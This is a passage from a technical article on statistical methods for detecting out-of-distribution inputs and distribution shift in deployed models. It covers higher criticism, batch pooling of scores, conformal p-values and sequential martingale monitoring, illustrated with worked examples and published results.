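Foreign inputs may also be too few to move the average much and too weak to stand out individually. Higher criticism is a method for this case. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, trace it to a story that the statistician John Tukey told in a 1976 course. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5 percent level. A senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the excess of significant results in standard deviations:

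HC(α) = √n × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

He suggested that a value of 2 or more shows that the tests as a whole have found something. The psychologist's value is −0.4, and reaching 2 would have taken 20 significant results.

In monitoring, each input's score gives a p-value, and each level α corresponds to a threshold on the score. HC(α) then compares the number of inputs above the threshold with the number expected in a clean batch. Nobody knows in advance which threshold will show the excess best. A low one lets in so many ordinary inputs that their chance variation hides the foreign ones, and a high one leaves few foreign inputs to count. Donoho and Jin therefore take the largest value over all levels up to a limit α₀, such as one half:

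HC* = max over α ≤ α₀ of HC(α)

The division by √(α(1 − α)) separates this test from a KS test. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013) explain in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* that the undivided gap varies most near the median, so the gap there dominates the KS statistic and a small excess in the tail barely changes it.

Tukey's cutoff of 2 is too low for a maximum over many levels. The smallest p-value can also produce a very high HC* by itself. In 1 percent of clean batches, the smallest of the n p-values is below 1/(100n), which is enough to raise HC* to about 10. A variant called HC⁺ avoids this by leaving out p-values of 1/n or less. Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated the critical values in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in batches of 1,000, HC* had to exceed 10.1 and HC⁺ only 3.95.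 The critical values hardly depend on batch size. At the 5 percent level, the critical value of HC⁺ rose from 3.17 for batches of 1,000 to 3.30 for batches of 125,000.

### A million scores, a thousand of them foreign

In their 2004 paper, Donoho and Jin drew a million scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They calculated higher criticism, replaced 1,000 of the scores with draws from a normal distribution with mean 2.04, and calculated it again. They repeated this 100 times. Their 2015 review describes an almost identical simulation. In that simulation, the higher criticism values for contaminated batches were well separated from those for clean ones.

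The expected counts follow from the two normal distributions.

| Threshold | Ordinary scores above it | Foreign scores above it | Excess, in standard deviations | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,727 | 514 | 3.3 | 2 percent |
| 3 | 1,349 | 167 | 4.5 | 11 percent |
| 3.5 | 232 | 72 | 4.7 | 24 percent |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 4.4 | 44 percent |
| 4.41 | 5 | 9 | 3.9 | 63 percent |

A clean batch would have about 233 scores above 3.5, give or take 15, and the contaminated batch has about 304. With a critical value of about 3.3, the count at this threshold alone would trigger an HC⁺ alarm in 89 percent of contaminated batches, and counts at other thresholds could trigger it in some of the rest. A test on the average score would detect 65 percent of contaminated batches, and a test on the highest score would detect 43 percent.

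Yet fewer than a quarter of the 304 high scores are foreign. A higher threshold improves the mixture but leaves fewer foreign inputs above it. By Bayes' rule, an input is equally likely to be ordinary or foreign when its score is

x = (ln 999 + d²/2) / d = 4.41

About nine foreign inputs and five ordinary ones score above this point. An operator who flagged all fourteen would be wrong about more than a third of them and would miss 991 of the 1,000 foreign inputs. The calculation already uses exact knowledge of both distributions, so a better threshold wouldn't help. The operator would need a different score or other information about the inputs.

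This may still be useful. One application Donoho and Jin suggest is the early detection of a biological attack, when a few places in a region report slightly more of some symptom than usual. Health officials would want to know before the figures for any one place became alarming.

### The detection boundary

To find out which contaminations a test can detect, Donoho and Jin let the batch grow while the foreign inputs become rarer and their effect slightly stronger:

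e = n^(−β)  
d = √(2r ln n)

β, between ½ and 1, measures how rare the foreign inputs are, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how much higher they tend to score. At β = ½, the batch contains √n foreign inputs. At r = 1, a typical foreign score is about as high as the highest ordinary score.

Now count the inputs above a threshold of √(2q ln n), where q is between r and 1. Apart from factors that change slowly with n, the counts are

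ordinary inputs: n^(1 − q)  
foreign inputs: n^(1 − β − (√q − √r)²)

The ordinary count varies by about its square root, n^((1 − q)/2). A test can detect the contamination in a large enough batch if, for some q, the foreign count grows faster than this variation. When r is below ¼, the best choice is q = 4r, which puts the threshold at 2d, twice as high as a typical foreign score. Inputs of both kinds are rare there, but the ordinary ones have thinned out more. When r is ¼ or more, the best choice is q = 1. Putting these values into the exponents gives the detection boundary:

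r = β − ½ for β between ½ and ¾  
r = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between ¾ and 1

Below the boundary, contamination is undetectable because, as n grows, the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate approaches 1 for even the best possible test, which is no better than guessing. Above it, higher criticism detects the contamination with a probability that approaches 1, and it works without the values of e or d. The boundary for a test on the highest score follows the second formula for every β, so this test is weaker than higher criticism when β is below ¾. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same weakness if the operator uses it as a batch alarm.

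Donoho and Jin also mark an estimable region, starting at r = β, where it is possible to tell which inputs are foreign. At a typical foreign score, the odds that the input is foreign are roughly e × exp(d²/2), or n^(r − β), which grows with batch size only if r is greater than β. The simulation had β = 0.5 and r = 0.15, so its contamination was detectable but not estimable.

For a batch of a million, the formulas give these effects, in standard deviations:

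| Foreign inputs | β | Detectable above | Estimable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The range between the last two columns is wide, especially for a few hundred foreign inputs. These values are only rough guides, because the theory describes what happens as n grows without limit. For example, the boundary for 1,000 foreign inputs is zero, which can't be exactly right for a batch of a million. By the bound of Shihab and colleagues, no test at the 5 percent level could have more than 34 percent power to detect 1,000 foreign inputs with an effect of 0.5.

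### Counting foreign inputs without naming them

An operator can sometimes estimate how many foreign inputs a batch contains without being able to identify them. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, illustrate this with seven reference scores between 5.42 and 7.11 and five new scores: 6.51, 7.56, 7.61, 7.84 and 11.5. Four of the new scores are higher than every reference score. But with only seven reference scores, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/8, so no input can be significant at the 5 percent level.

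The new score is higher in 31 of the 35 pairs of a new and a reference score, and a rank test on all five new scores together gives a p-value of 0.03. To find out how many of the five inputs are foreign, Magnani and colleagues use closed testing, which repeats the test on every subset. Every subset of four is still significant, so a single foreign input can't explain the result, but some subsets of three are not significant. They conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least two of the five inputs are foreign. They can also say that at least two of the four highest-scoring inputs are foreign, and at least one of the three highest, but they can't be sure that either of the top two is.

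They also tried their method on simulated particle collisions, where the foreign inputs were events of a type absent from the reference data. Each batch had 10,000 events, and the false-alarm rate was at most 10 percent. With 500 foreign events, the method detected contamination in 69 percent of batches, but its median lower bound on the number of foreign events was only 68. The Simes test, which raises an alarm exactly when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag at least one input, detected contamination in 4 percent. With 1,000 foreign events, the detection rates were 98 percent for the method and 54 percent for the Simes test, and the method's median bound was 624. The method can therefore detect contamination even when there are too few foreign events for it to give a useful count.

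Shihab and colleagues had less success with a lower bound on the share of questions a model was trained on. The bound holds for any distribution of scores, but it never rose above zero in tests with 512 items. They estimate that certifying a share of 10 to 20 percent would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each of the groups they compare.

### Which method suits which batch

The table sorts contaminations by how common the foreign inputs are and how far their scores stand out. "Rare" means the number of foreign inputs is well below √n, which is 100 in a batch of 10,000 and 1,000 in a batch of a million.

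| | Strong effect | Weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A per-input threshold finds most of the foreign inputs. A test on the average usually misses them. | Higher criticism detects contamination above the detection boundary. No threshold on the score reliably identifies the inputs. |
| Common | A per-input threshold and a test on the average both work. | A test on the average detects the contamination. No threshold on the score reliably identifies the inputs. |

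Arias-Castro and Wang support the difference between the rows with simulations of a million scores. They compared several tests with the likelihood ratio test, the best possible test when both distributions and the share of foreign inputs are known. When 63,096 scores were foreign, a t-test on the average came close to it, and higher criticism was slightly behind. An effect of 0.063 standard deviations would be too small to detect in any one of those inputs, but it would move the average by four standard errors. With 251 foreign scores, the t-test had little power and higher criticism did well. With 16, higher criticism almost matched the likelihood ratio test. They also prove that when foreign inputs are rare, the t-test needs an effect that grows as a power of n, while higher criticism needs one that grows only as √(ln n).

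### What higher criticism assumes

The monitor needs a very accurate estimate of the distribution of ordinary scores, especially in the tail. In the million-score example, if ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 1.02 instead of the 1 the operator assumed, a clean batch would have about 300 scores above 3.5, almost the same as the 304 in the contaminated batch.

An example in Donoho and Jin's 2015 review shows how much this can matter with real data. They compared the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukemia and calculated higher criticism from the gene scores. If the scores of unaffected genes follow a normal distribution, the p-value is about 0.00005. When they instead estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the data, it was about 0.01. Both are significant at the 5 percent level, but the second is 200 times as large.

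An operator who estimates the tail from reference data needs a great deal of it. Shihab and colleagues give the effective size of a batch of n inputs, when the reference set has m, as

1 / (1/n + 1/m)

With a million reference scores, the excess above 3.5 in the example falls from 4.7 to 3.3 standard deviations. With the 10,000 photographs that the clinic's developers used, it falls to about 0.5, because only two or three of those photographs would score above 3.5, far too few to estimate how many to expect in a million.

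A small reference set also limits how strict the levels can be. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) shows that leaving out the most lenient levels loses little power, but leaving out the strictest can make very rare signals undetectable, however strong they are. For example, 1,000 reference scores can't give a conformal p-value below about 0.001. A clean batch of a million has about 1,000 p-values at or below that level, give or take 32, so a dozen foreign inputs would be too few to stand out from that variation, however unusual each one was.

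Standard higher criticism also assumes independent p-values. Magnani and colleagues note that conformal p-values are dependent, so the bounds that other researchers have derived from higher criticism don't apply to them. Correlated inputs are another problem. According to Donoho and Jin, the standard method can be unsatisfactory when correlations are strong, though a modified version can use correlations that are known or accurately estimated.

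The method also detects only an excess of high scores. Magnani and colleagues constructed foreign inputs that produce no such excess by repeatedly drawing three ordinary inputs and keeping the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. The scores of these foreign inputs were bunched more tightly than ordinary scores, and most of the tests in the study missed the inputs. A rank test that first estimates the shape of the foreign distribution from the data did detect them.

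Finally, detecting a contamination above the detection boundary may still take an impractically large batch. According to the 2015 review, detection changes fairly sharply from easy to nearly impossible for reasonably large batches, but in 2004 Donoho and Jin left open whether their theory describes small ones. They calculated that √n foreign inputs with r = 0.05, which is above the boundary, would produce an expected excess of 1.6 standard deviations in a batch of a million and 2.3 in a batch of ten billion, where the approximate critical value is 2.5. At 2,000 photographs a month, the clinic would take almost 42 years to collect a million.

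## Pooling single-input scores, and how many inputs are needed

Higher criticism combines the scores of many inputs to detect a few out-of-distribution ones among them. When a large share of the batch has changed, simpler statistics such as the average score work well. A few dozen inputs can then be enough to detect a change that is almost invisible in any one of them.

### Is a single input just a batch of one?

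For one common batch test, the Mann–Whitney test, OOD detection is the special case where the batch has one input. The test counts the pairs of a batch input and a reference input in which the batch input has the higher score. Magnani and colleagues point out that, for a batch of one, this is the same as the test based on the input's conformal p-value, which is its rank among the reference scores. The null hypothesis is also the same, that everything came from P.

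The two tests have different alternative hypotheses. A single input is foreign if it comes from a region where P has little or no probability. A batch can differ from P even when each of its inputs is ordinary, as in the month of older-camera pictures, because the proportions can change, and no test on one picture can detect that.

Errors are also counted per batch instead of per input. Suppose the clinic tests each of 35 ordinary photographs at the 5 percent level. The chance of at least one flag is 83 percent, so a single flag isn't enough to signal a shift in the batch. Testing each photograph at a level of 0.05/35, or about 0.14 percent, keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole batch below 5 percent. But if a shift raises all the scores by half a standard deviation, this rule detects it in only about 20 percent of batches, while a test on the average of the same 35 scores detects it in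 90 percent.

An alarm on a single input calls for holding back that input, while an alarm on a batch calls for investigating the whole batch. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) describe both tasks as hypothesis tests, but they consider single-example detection "not well adapted for detecting distribution shifts".

### How averaging strengthens a weak score

Suppose that ordinary scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that after a shift every input's score comes from the same distribution moved up by d. The difference between a shifted score and an ordinary one then has a mean of d and a variance of 2, so

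AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. A detector with a false-alarm rate of α flags scores above z_α, which is 1.645 when α is 5 percent. The share of shifted inputs that it catches is Φ(d − z_α).

The average of n independent scores also moves up by d, but its standard deviation is only 1/√n. The shift therefore amounts to d√n standard errors. To detect it with a probability of 1 − β, the test needs d√n to be at least z_α + z_β, which gives

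n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² / d²

For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 90 percent, the numerator is (1.645 + 1.282)², or 8.56. (The formula for diluted batches in the previous section is the same, with ed in place of d and a power of 80 percent.)

| d | AUROC | Shifted inputs caught at 5 percent false alarms | Batch size for 90 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 6 percent | 857 |
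| 0.25 | 0.57 | 8 percent | 138 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13 percent | 35 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26 percent | 9 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64 percent | 3 |

When d is 0.5, the per-input detector misses 87 percent of shifted inputs, but averaging 35 of its scores gives a batch test with 90 percent power. To reach that power with one input, the detector would need a d of 2.93, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.98.

These batch sizes assume a very large reference set. With m reference scores, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 1/n + 1/m, and the formula becomes

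n ≈ 1 / (d²/(z_α + z_β)² − 1/m)

For a d of 0.5, the clinic would need a batch of 36 inputs if it had 1,000 reference scores, and 53 if it had 100. With only 35 reference scores, it would need about 1,600 inputs, and with 34 or fewer, no batch would be large enough. Magnani and colleagues note that, for a given total number of inputs, a rank test has the most power when the two sets are the same size, which here would mean 69 inputs in each.

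The formulas also assume independent inputs. If every two scores in a batch had a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because one technician took all the photographs, the variance of the average would never fall below 0.05. No batch size would then give 90 percent power to detect a d of 0.5.

### Counting flags

A clinic that already runs a per-input detector may have kept only its flags. If nothing has changed, each of n independent inputs produces a flag with probability α, and the number of flags follows a binomial distribution. The excess, in standard deviations, is

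(flags − nα) / √(nα(1 − α))

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 500 ordinary photographs produce 25 flags on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If the clinic gets 40 flags, that is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. The probability of getting 40 or more by chance is 0.3 percent, so this would be a clear batch alarm, even though more than half of the individual flags may well be false.

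Counting flags ignores how far each score lies above or below the threshold. With d at 0.5, the clinic could raise an alarm at ten or more flags in a batch of 110, with a false-alarm rate just under 5 percent and a power of 90 percent. Averaging the scores achieves the same power with 35 inputs, so it usually makes sense to use the scores when they are available. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), which describes Detectron, applies KS tests to continuous scores, such as the entropy of the model's predictions for each input, which measures the model's uncertainty.

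The calculation for 500 photographs assumes the rate is exactly 5 percent, but the clinic estimated its threshold from reference data. With about 1,000 reference scores, the true rate typically differs from 5 percent by about 0.7 percentage points, so the expected number of flags could easily be 22 or 28 instead of 25. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation of the count from 4.9 to 6.0, which puts 40 flags only 2.5 standard deviations above 25.

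### Why valid p-values can give an invalid batch test

The same uncertainty can seriously mislead an operator who combines conformal p-values. Fisher's method, which dates from the 1920s, adds up their logarithms:

T = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If the n p-values are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Five inputs that each have a p-value of 0.15 give a T of 19.0, which exceeds the critical value of 18.3 at the 5 percent level. The batch is therefore significant, although none of the five inputs is significant alone.

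Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they are all computed from the same reference scores. If the reference set happens to contain few high scores, every p-value in the batch tends to be slightly too low. Bates and colleagues proved that, with m reference inputs, the terms for any two ordinary inputs have a correlation of exactly 1/(m + 2).

For 1,000 reference inputs, the correlation is about 0.001, which looks harmless. But in a batch of 3,000, each term is correlated with 2,999 others, and 2,999 times 0.001 is about 3. The variance of T is therefore about 1 + 3 = 4 times what Fisher's method assumes, and its standard deviation is twice as large. The critical value should be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean but is really only 0.82 above it. Ordinary batches exceed that 20.5 percent of the time. In general, for large sets, the false-alarm rate is

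1 − Φ(z_α / √(1 + n/m))

If the batch is a tenth the size of the reference set, a nominal 5 percent false-alarm rate becomes 5.8 percent. If the two are the same size, it becomes 12 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the batch grows relative to the reference set. For the clinic's 2,000 photographs a month, the rate would be 17 percent with 1,000 reference photographs and 6.7 percent with 10,000.

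These rates are averages over all possible reference sets, and an unlucky set can give a much worse rate. When the batch is three times as large as the reference set, one reference set in ten gives a false-alarm rate of about 72 percent or more.

Each p-value here is valid on its own, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works with these p-values, as described earlier. But Fisher's method fails because it adds up thousands of small errors, all in the same direction.

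### Repairing the test

Bates and colleagues correct Fisher's method by allowing for the larger spread. A chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom has a mean of 2n, so the corrected statistic is

2n + (T − 2n) / √(1 + n/m)

The operator compares the corrected statistic with the original critical value. Dividing all of T by √(1 + n/m) would shrink its mean as well as its spread, which would make the test too conservative. The corrected test is accurate when both sets are large. For very small sets, Magnani and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which is exact because p-values recalculated from shuffled scores depend on one another in the same way as the real ones.

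Another option is to average the conformal p-values. Magnani and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test, whose critical values already account for the shared reference set. With 100 reference inputs, a batch of 100 and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the test raises an alarm when the average p-value is 0.453 or lower. A rule valid under any kind of dependence would require an average of 0.05 or lower, so knowing how conformal p-values depend on each other makes the test far more powerful.

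Detectron sets its critical value without a formula, by running the whole procedure 100 times on random sets of ordinary inputs and using the results. An operator can do the same for any pooled statistic, provided there are enough ordinary inputs to form the sets.

The corrected Fisher test and the rank test still guarantee the false-alarm rate only on average over reference sets. When the batch is three times as large as the reference set, the corrected Fisher test has a false-alarm rate of at least 14 percent for one in ten reference sets. The calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues address this because they are valid for most reference sets and independent once the reference set is fixed. In simulations with ordinary batches of various sizes, Fisher's method stayed valid with these p-values but not with standard ones. However, they reduce power somewhat, and on one collection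 of handwritten digits the share of contaminated batches detected fell from 97 to 81 percent.

### What pooling gained in experiments

Bates and colleagues tested individual detection and pooling on seven public datasets. Both used scores from an isolation forest, which rates an input as unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. For individual detection, 10 percent of the test inputs were outliers, and the target false discovery rate (the expected share of flagged inputs that are not outliers) was 20 percent. For pooling, they divided the inputs into batches of ten. Ninety percent of the batches contained no outliers, and the rest were half outliers. They combined the p-values in each batch with Fisher's method and set a target false discovery rate of 10 percent for batches.

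| Dataset | Outliers identified individually | Contaminated batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| ALOI (photographs of objects) | 0 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Forest cover | 1 percent | 18 percent |
| Mammography | 18 percent | 60 percent |
| Handwritten digits | 42 percent | 97 percent |
| Credit-card fraud | 68 percent | 98 percent |
| Network intrusions | 75 percent | 100 percent |
| Space shuttle sensors | 98 percent | 100 percent |

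The standard version of Fisher's method caused little trouble here because the batches were tiny compared with the reference sets. The average false discovery rate stayed below 10 percent on every dataset. However, the two columns measure different things, because detecting a contaminated batch of digits doesn't reveal which five of its ten inputs are outliers. The design also favors pooling because the outliers arrive together. If the same outliers were spread evenly over all the batches, each batch would contain fewer of them and be harder to detect.

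Dadalto and colleagues pool first across scores and then across images. They calculate 14 scores for each image, including maximum softmax, energy and Mahalanobis, and convert each score into a p-value using its rank among the scores of ordinary images. Fisher's method then combines the 14 p-values into one number per image. The p-values are strongly correlated, because an image that looks ordinary to one score usually looks ordinary to the others, so the researchers rescale the chi-squared distribution to correct for this. To test a batch, they use a KS test to compare its combined numbers with those of 1,000 reference images.

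On photographs of new classes, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.930 for single images and 0.957 for batches of three, with the latter calculated over whole batches. Batches of eight were enough to separate completely foreign batches from ordinary ones perfectly. The gain at three images is smaller than the normal model predicts for an average, which would reach an AUROC of 0.995. A KS test checks for any difference between two distributions, in either direction, and three values are very few for that. One of the 14 scores, based on the network's gradients, had a lower AUROC for batches of three (0.674) than for single images (0.844). An operator with a good score and a very small batch might therefore do better to average the scores than to use a KS test.

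The average can also indicate how severe a change is. Dadalto and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and pixelation, to ImageNet photographs and made each one gradually stronger. The combined score, averaged over the latest 64 images, had a mean correlation of 0.96 with the model's accuracy, which the monitor had no access to. This was an easy test, though, because accuracy fell as the corruption got stronger, so any score that responded steadily to the corruption would correlate with accuracy.

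### The remote-sensing comparison

On Almansour and Tonguz's aerial photographs, the six per-image scores had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77, but detected only 12 to 17 percent of the shifted images at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. But window tests often detected the same shift with 16 to 64 images, and the Cramér–von Mises test needed only 16.

The sample-size formula helps explain these results. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to a d of about 0.8, and 0.77 to about 1.1. A test on the average score would need 8 to 14 images for 90 percent power. At high thresholds, the real scores caught fewer shifted images than the model predicts. With an AUROC of 0.77, the Mahalanobis score should have caught about 28 percent of shifted images at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but it caught 15 percent. A monitor that counted the images flagged at that threshold would need about 80 images.

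Part of the window tests' advantage may come from using the network's features, which contain much more information than a single score, rather than from pooling. Almansour and Tonguz also calculated the detection rate only on shifted windows, where a test that always raised an alarm would get a perfect result, so the published rates don't show how often the tests would raise false alarms on ordinary windows. The results varied between networks and between collections of photographs, so a window of 16 may be too small for other networks or photographs.

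### Testing whether the batch is worse

An operator may care only about a rise in the average score, not a fall. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposes a test called D-SOS for this case. Its null hypothesis is that the batch is not substantively worse than the reference data, which is weaker than saying the two distributions are equal. The user can choose any score for which higher values are worse.

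D-SOS compares the share of batch scores above a threshold with the share of reference scores above it, at many thresholds. This is in effect a flag count that doesn't depend on a single threshold. The statistic is a weighted AUROC between the batch and reference scores. The unweighted AUROC is the Mann–Whitney count divided by the number of pairs, and is close to 0.5 when nothing has changed. The weights make differences among the highest scores count most, so a change among inputs that all look safe has little effect.

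The meaning of "worse" depends on the score. Kamulete illustrates this with measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. In one trial, the batch consisted of flowers from the densest regions of the data. An isolation-forest score gave no sign that the batch was worse, because these were the most typical flowers. But scores based on a classifier's errors and on its uncertainty gave much stronger evidence that it was worse, because two of the species overlap in those regions and the classifier often confuses them.

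In another trial, Kamulete split the flowers at random, so there was no real shift. A domain-classifier score still gave a p-value of about 0.004, while the other scores showed nothing unusual. Kamulete presents this as the kind of false alarm that makes people distrust tests of equality. The example is weaker than it seems, because any valid test will occasionally produce such a p-value by chance.

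As with other batch tests, the reference scores must come from inputs that were not used to fit the scoring model. *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the manual for Kamulete's software, warns that the test is invalid otherwise.

### When the score does not respond to the change

Pooling reduces random variation, but it can't add information the scores lack. If the distribution of scores is the same before and after a shift, d is zero and the formula gives an infinite batch size. The ALOI result is probably close to this case. Half the inputs in each contaminated batch were outliers, yet Fisher's method detected only one such batch in a thousand, so the isolation forest must have scored most of the outliers much like ordinary inputs.

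Dadalto and colleagues report another possible case. They tested batches of three images showing drawings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects, on which the classifier was far less accurate. The gradient-based score had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than chance. The KS test also weakened this score on new classes, so the test may be partly responsible for the result.

Pooling can reveal a shift even when the AUROC for single inputs is 0.5. Suppose the scores of shifted inputs have the same mean as those of ordinary inputs but half the standard deviation. A shifted input is then equally likely to score higher or lower than an ordinary one, and the average score doesn't change. But the cumulative distributions differ by up to 0.16, and a KS test on a batch of 200 would almost always detect that. A shift may also lower the scores, and a test that flags only high averages will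 miss it.

An operator who doesn't know what will change can use several scores, as Dadalto and colleagues do. But trying many combinations of scores and tests on a batch and reporting the lowest p-value raises the chance of a false alarm with every attempt. Magnani and colleagues instead choose the combination with the help of a separate set of ordinary inputs, while the remaining reference inputs and the batch are mixed without labels. They separate the two only after making the choice, then run the chosen test. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the choice can't favor the batch over the reference inputs.

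### Looking for the responsible inputs after an alarm

After a batch alarm, inspecting the highest-scoring inputs first is a sensible way to look for a cause, but the batch's p-value doesn't measure how many of those inputs are out-of-distribution.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are foreign and that their scores are half a standard deviation higher on average. The average score of the batch rises by 0.05 standard deviations, which is five standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.0000003. The operator can be almost certain that the batch has changed, but about 72 of the 100 highest-scoring inputs are ordinary. If the whole batch has shifted, as when a clinic replaces its camera, ranking inputs by score is even less useful, because the lowest-scoring inputs come from the new distribution too.

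To claim that particular inputs are foreign, the operator needs a procedure that controls errors per input, such as Benjamini–Hochberg, but with scores this weak it would usually flag nothing. The closed-testing bounds of Magnani and colleagues allow a more limited claim, about how many inputs in a group are foreign. They hold for all groups at once, so the operator may choose a group after seeing the scores. In simulations, bounds built on the Simes test were better for very small groups of top-scoring inputs, and those built on the Mann–Whitney and Fisher tests were better for moderately large ones.

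## Monitoring over time, and telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

The false-alarm rate of a batch test applies to one test on one batch, but a monitor repeats the test for as long as the model is in service. Suppose nothing changes and the clinic runs a 5 percent test on each day's photographs. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

Over a year, the clinic should expect about 18 false alarms.

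A Bonferroni correction solves this for a known number of tests. With one test a day for 30 days, each test runs at 0.05/30, or 0.17 percent. Under the normal model of the previous section, each day's batch must then be about twice as large to keep 90 percent power. A monitor with no end date needs levels that shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 5 percent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) examines a schedule in which the level of the i-th test is proportional to 1/i². With a total of 5 percent, the level is about 0.003 percent on day 30 and 0.00002 percent at the end of the first year, so a late change must be very large to trigger an alarm.

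The clinic could instead test all the photographs it has collected so far each day. These tests share data, so false alarms build up more slowly. Even so, testing the growing data ten times at even intervals raises the false-alarm rate of a two-sided 5 percent test to about 19 percent, and with no limit on the number of tests the rate approaches 100 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated repeated checking with streams of up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes. An ordinary confidence bound stayed within its intended 10 percent error rate when they calculated it once, but quickly exceeded that rate when they recalculated it as data arrived.

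### Betting that something has changed

A sequential test stays valid however often the operator looks at it. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new input. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so in that case the capital neither grows nor shrinks on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Ville's inequality limits how often its value gets large:

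Probability(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose every gambler stops on reaching c. Because the bets are fair, the gamblers' average final capital is at most 1. If more than 1/c of them reached c, their capital alone would push the average above 1. An alarm set at a capital of 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of going off falsely, and one set at 100 has at most a 1 percent chance, even if the monitor runs forever.

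*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) places these bets on conformal p-values, which gives a conformal test martingale. Each p-value comes from ranking the new observation among all observations so far, including itself, with ties broken at random. The p-values in the previous section were correlated because they shared a fixed reference set. Here, each observation joins the reference set after its p-value is computed, and if the whole stream is exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

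A gambler who expects small p-values can multiply their capital by 1.5 − p at each step, a factor that averages 1 when nothing has changed. In the following run, the inputs become more unusual from the fifth onward.

| Input | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
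| 6 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 2.78 |

If every later p-value were 0.1, the capital would pass 20 after six more inputs and 100 after eleven. Each of these inputs could be ordinary, since one in ten ordinary inputs has a p-value of 0.1 or less.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package that includes such martingales, distinguishes two uses of conformal p-values. Outlier screening uses them to find observations that look unusual, and a martingale uses them to check whether the stream as a whole still behaves as it did before.

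### When the capital runs down

In an unchanged stream, the average capital stays at 1 only because the capital grows very large in a few lucky runs. In a typical run with the multiplier 1.5 − p, it shrinks by about 4 percent per input and is down to about 0.01 after 100 ordinary inputs. If every p-value were then 0.1, the capital would need 28 more inputs to reach 100, compared with 14 starting from 1. After a month of 2,000 ordinary photographs, it would need about 280.

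Vovk and colleagues use a more cautious strategy called the Simple Jumper. It divides the capital between betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting, and moves a little of it among the three at each step. Its median capital still falls to 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million ordinary observations.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which dates from 1954, avoids this problem by measuring how much the capital has grown since its lowest earlier point. In the run above, it would give 2.78/0.69, or about 4.1, after the eighth input. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since each earlier point. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the standard versions of both procedures make very strong assumptions about the distributions before and after the change. The conformal versions require only that the stream be exchangeable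 until the change.

These procedures will eventually raise a false alarm, but they instead guarantee that with a threshold of c, the average wait for one is at least c observations. A threshold of 24,000 would give the clinic an average of at least a year between false alarms. Individual waits vary widely, though. When Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a threshold of a million, the average wait was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the runs raised an alarm within 320,000.

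They trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then tested the procedures on a stream of 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. The alarm went off when the capital reached 100. The median delay after the switch was 70 wines when the score was a random forest's signed error (the true rating minus the prediction) and 222 when it was the size of the error. When the score was the size of another type of model's errors, at least a quarter of the runs ended without an alarm. The median delay was 29 wines for a score that ignored the ratings and measured only the distance to the nearest training wine.

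The fastest score in this experiment therefore doesn't depend on the model's errors. An alarm based on distance shows that the wines are different, while one based on errors shows that the relation between predictions and ratings has changed. If a model predicts well on new inputs, a test on its errors may never raise an alarm. Vovk and colleagues consider this sensible because the model doesn't need retraining.

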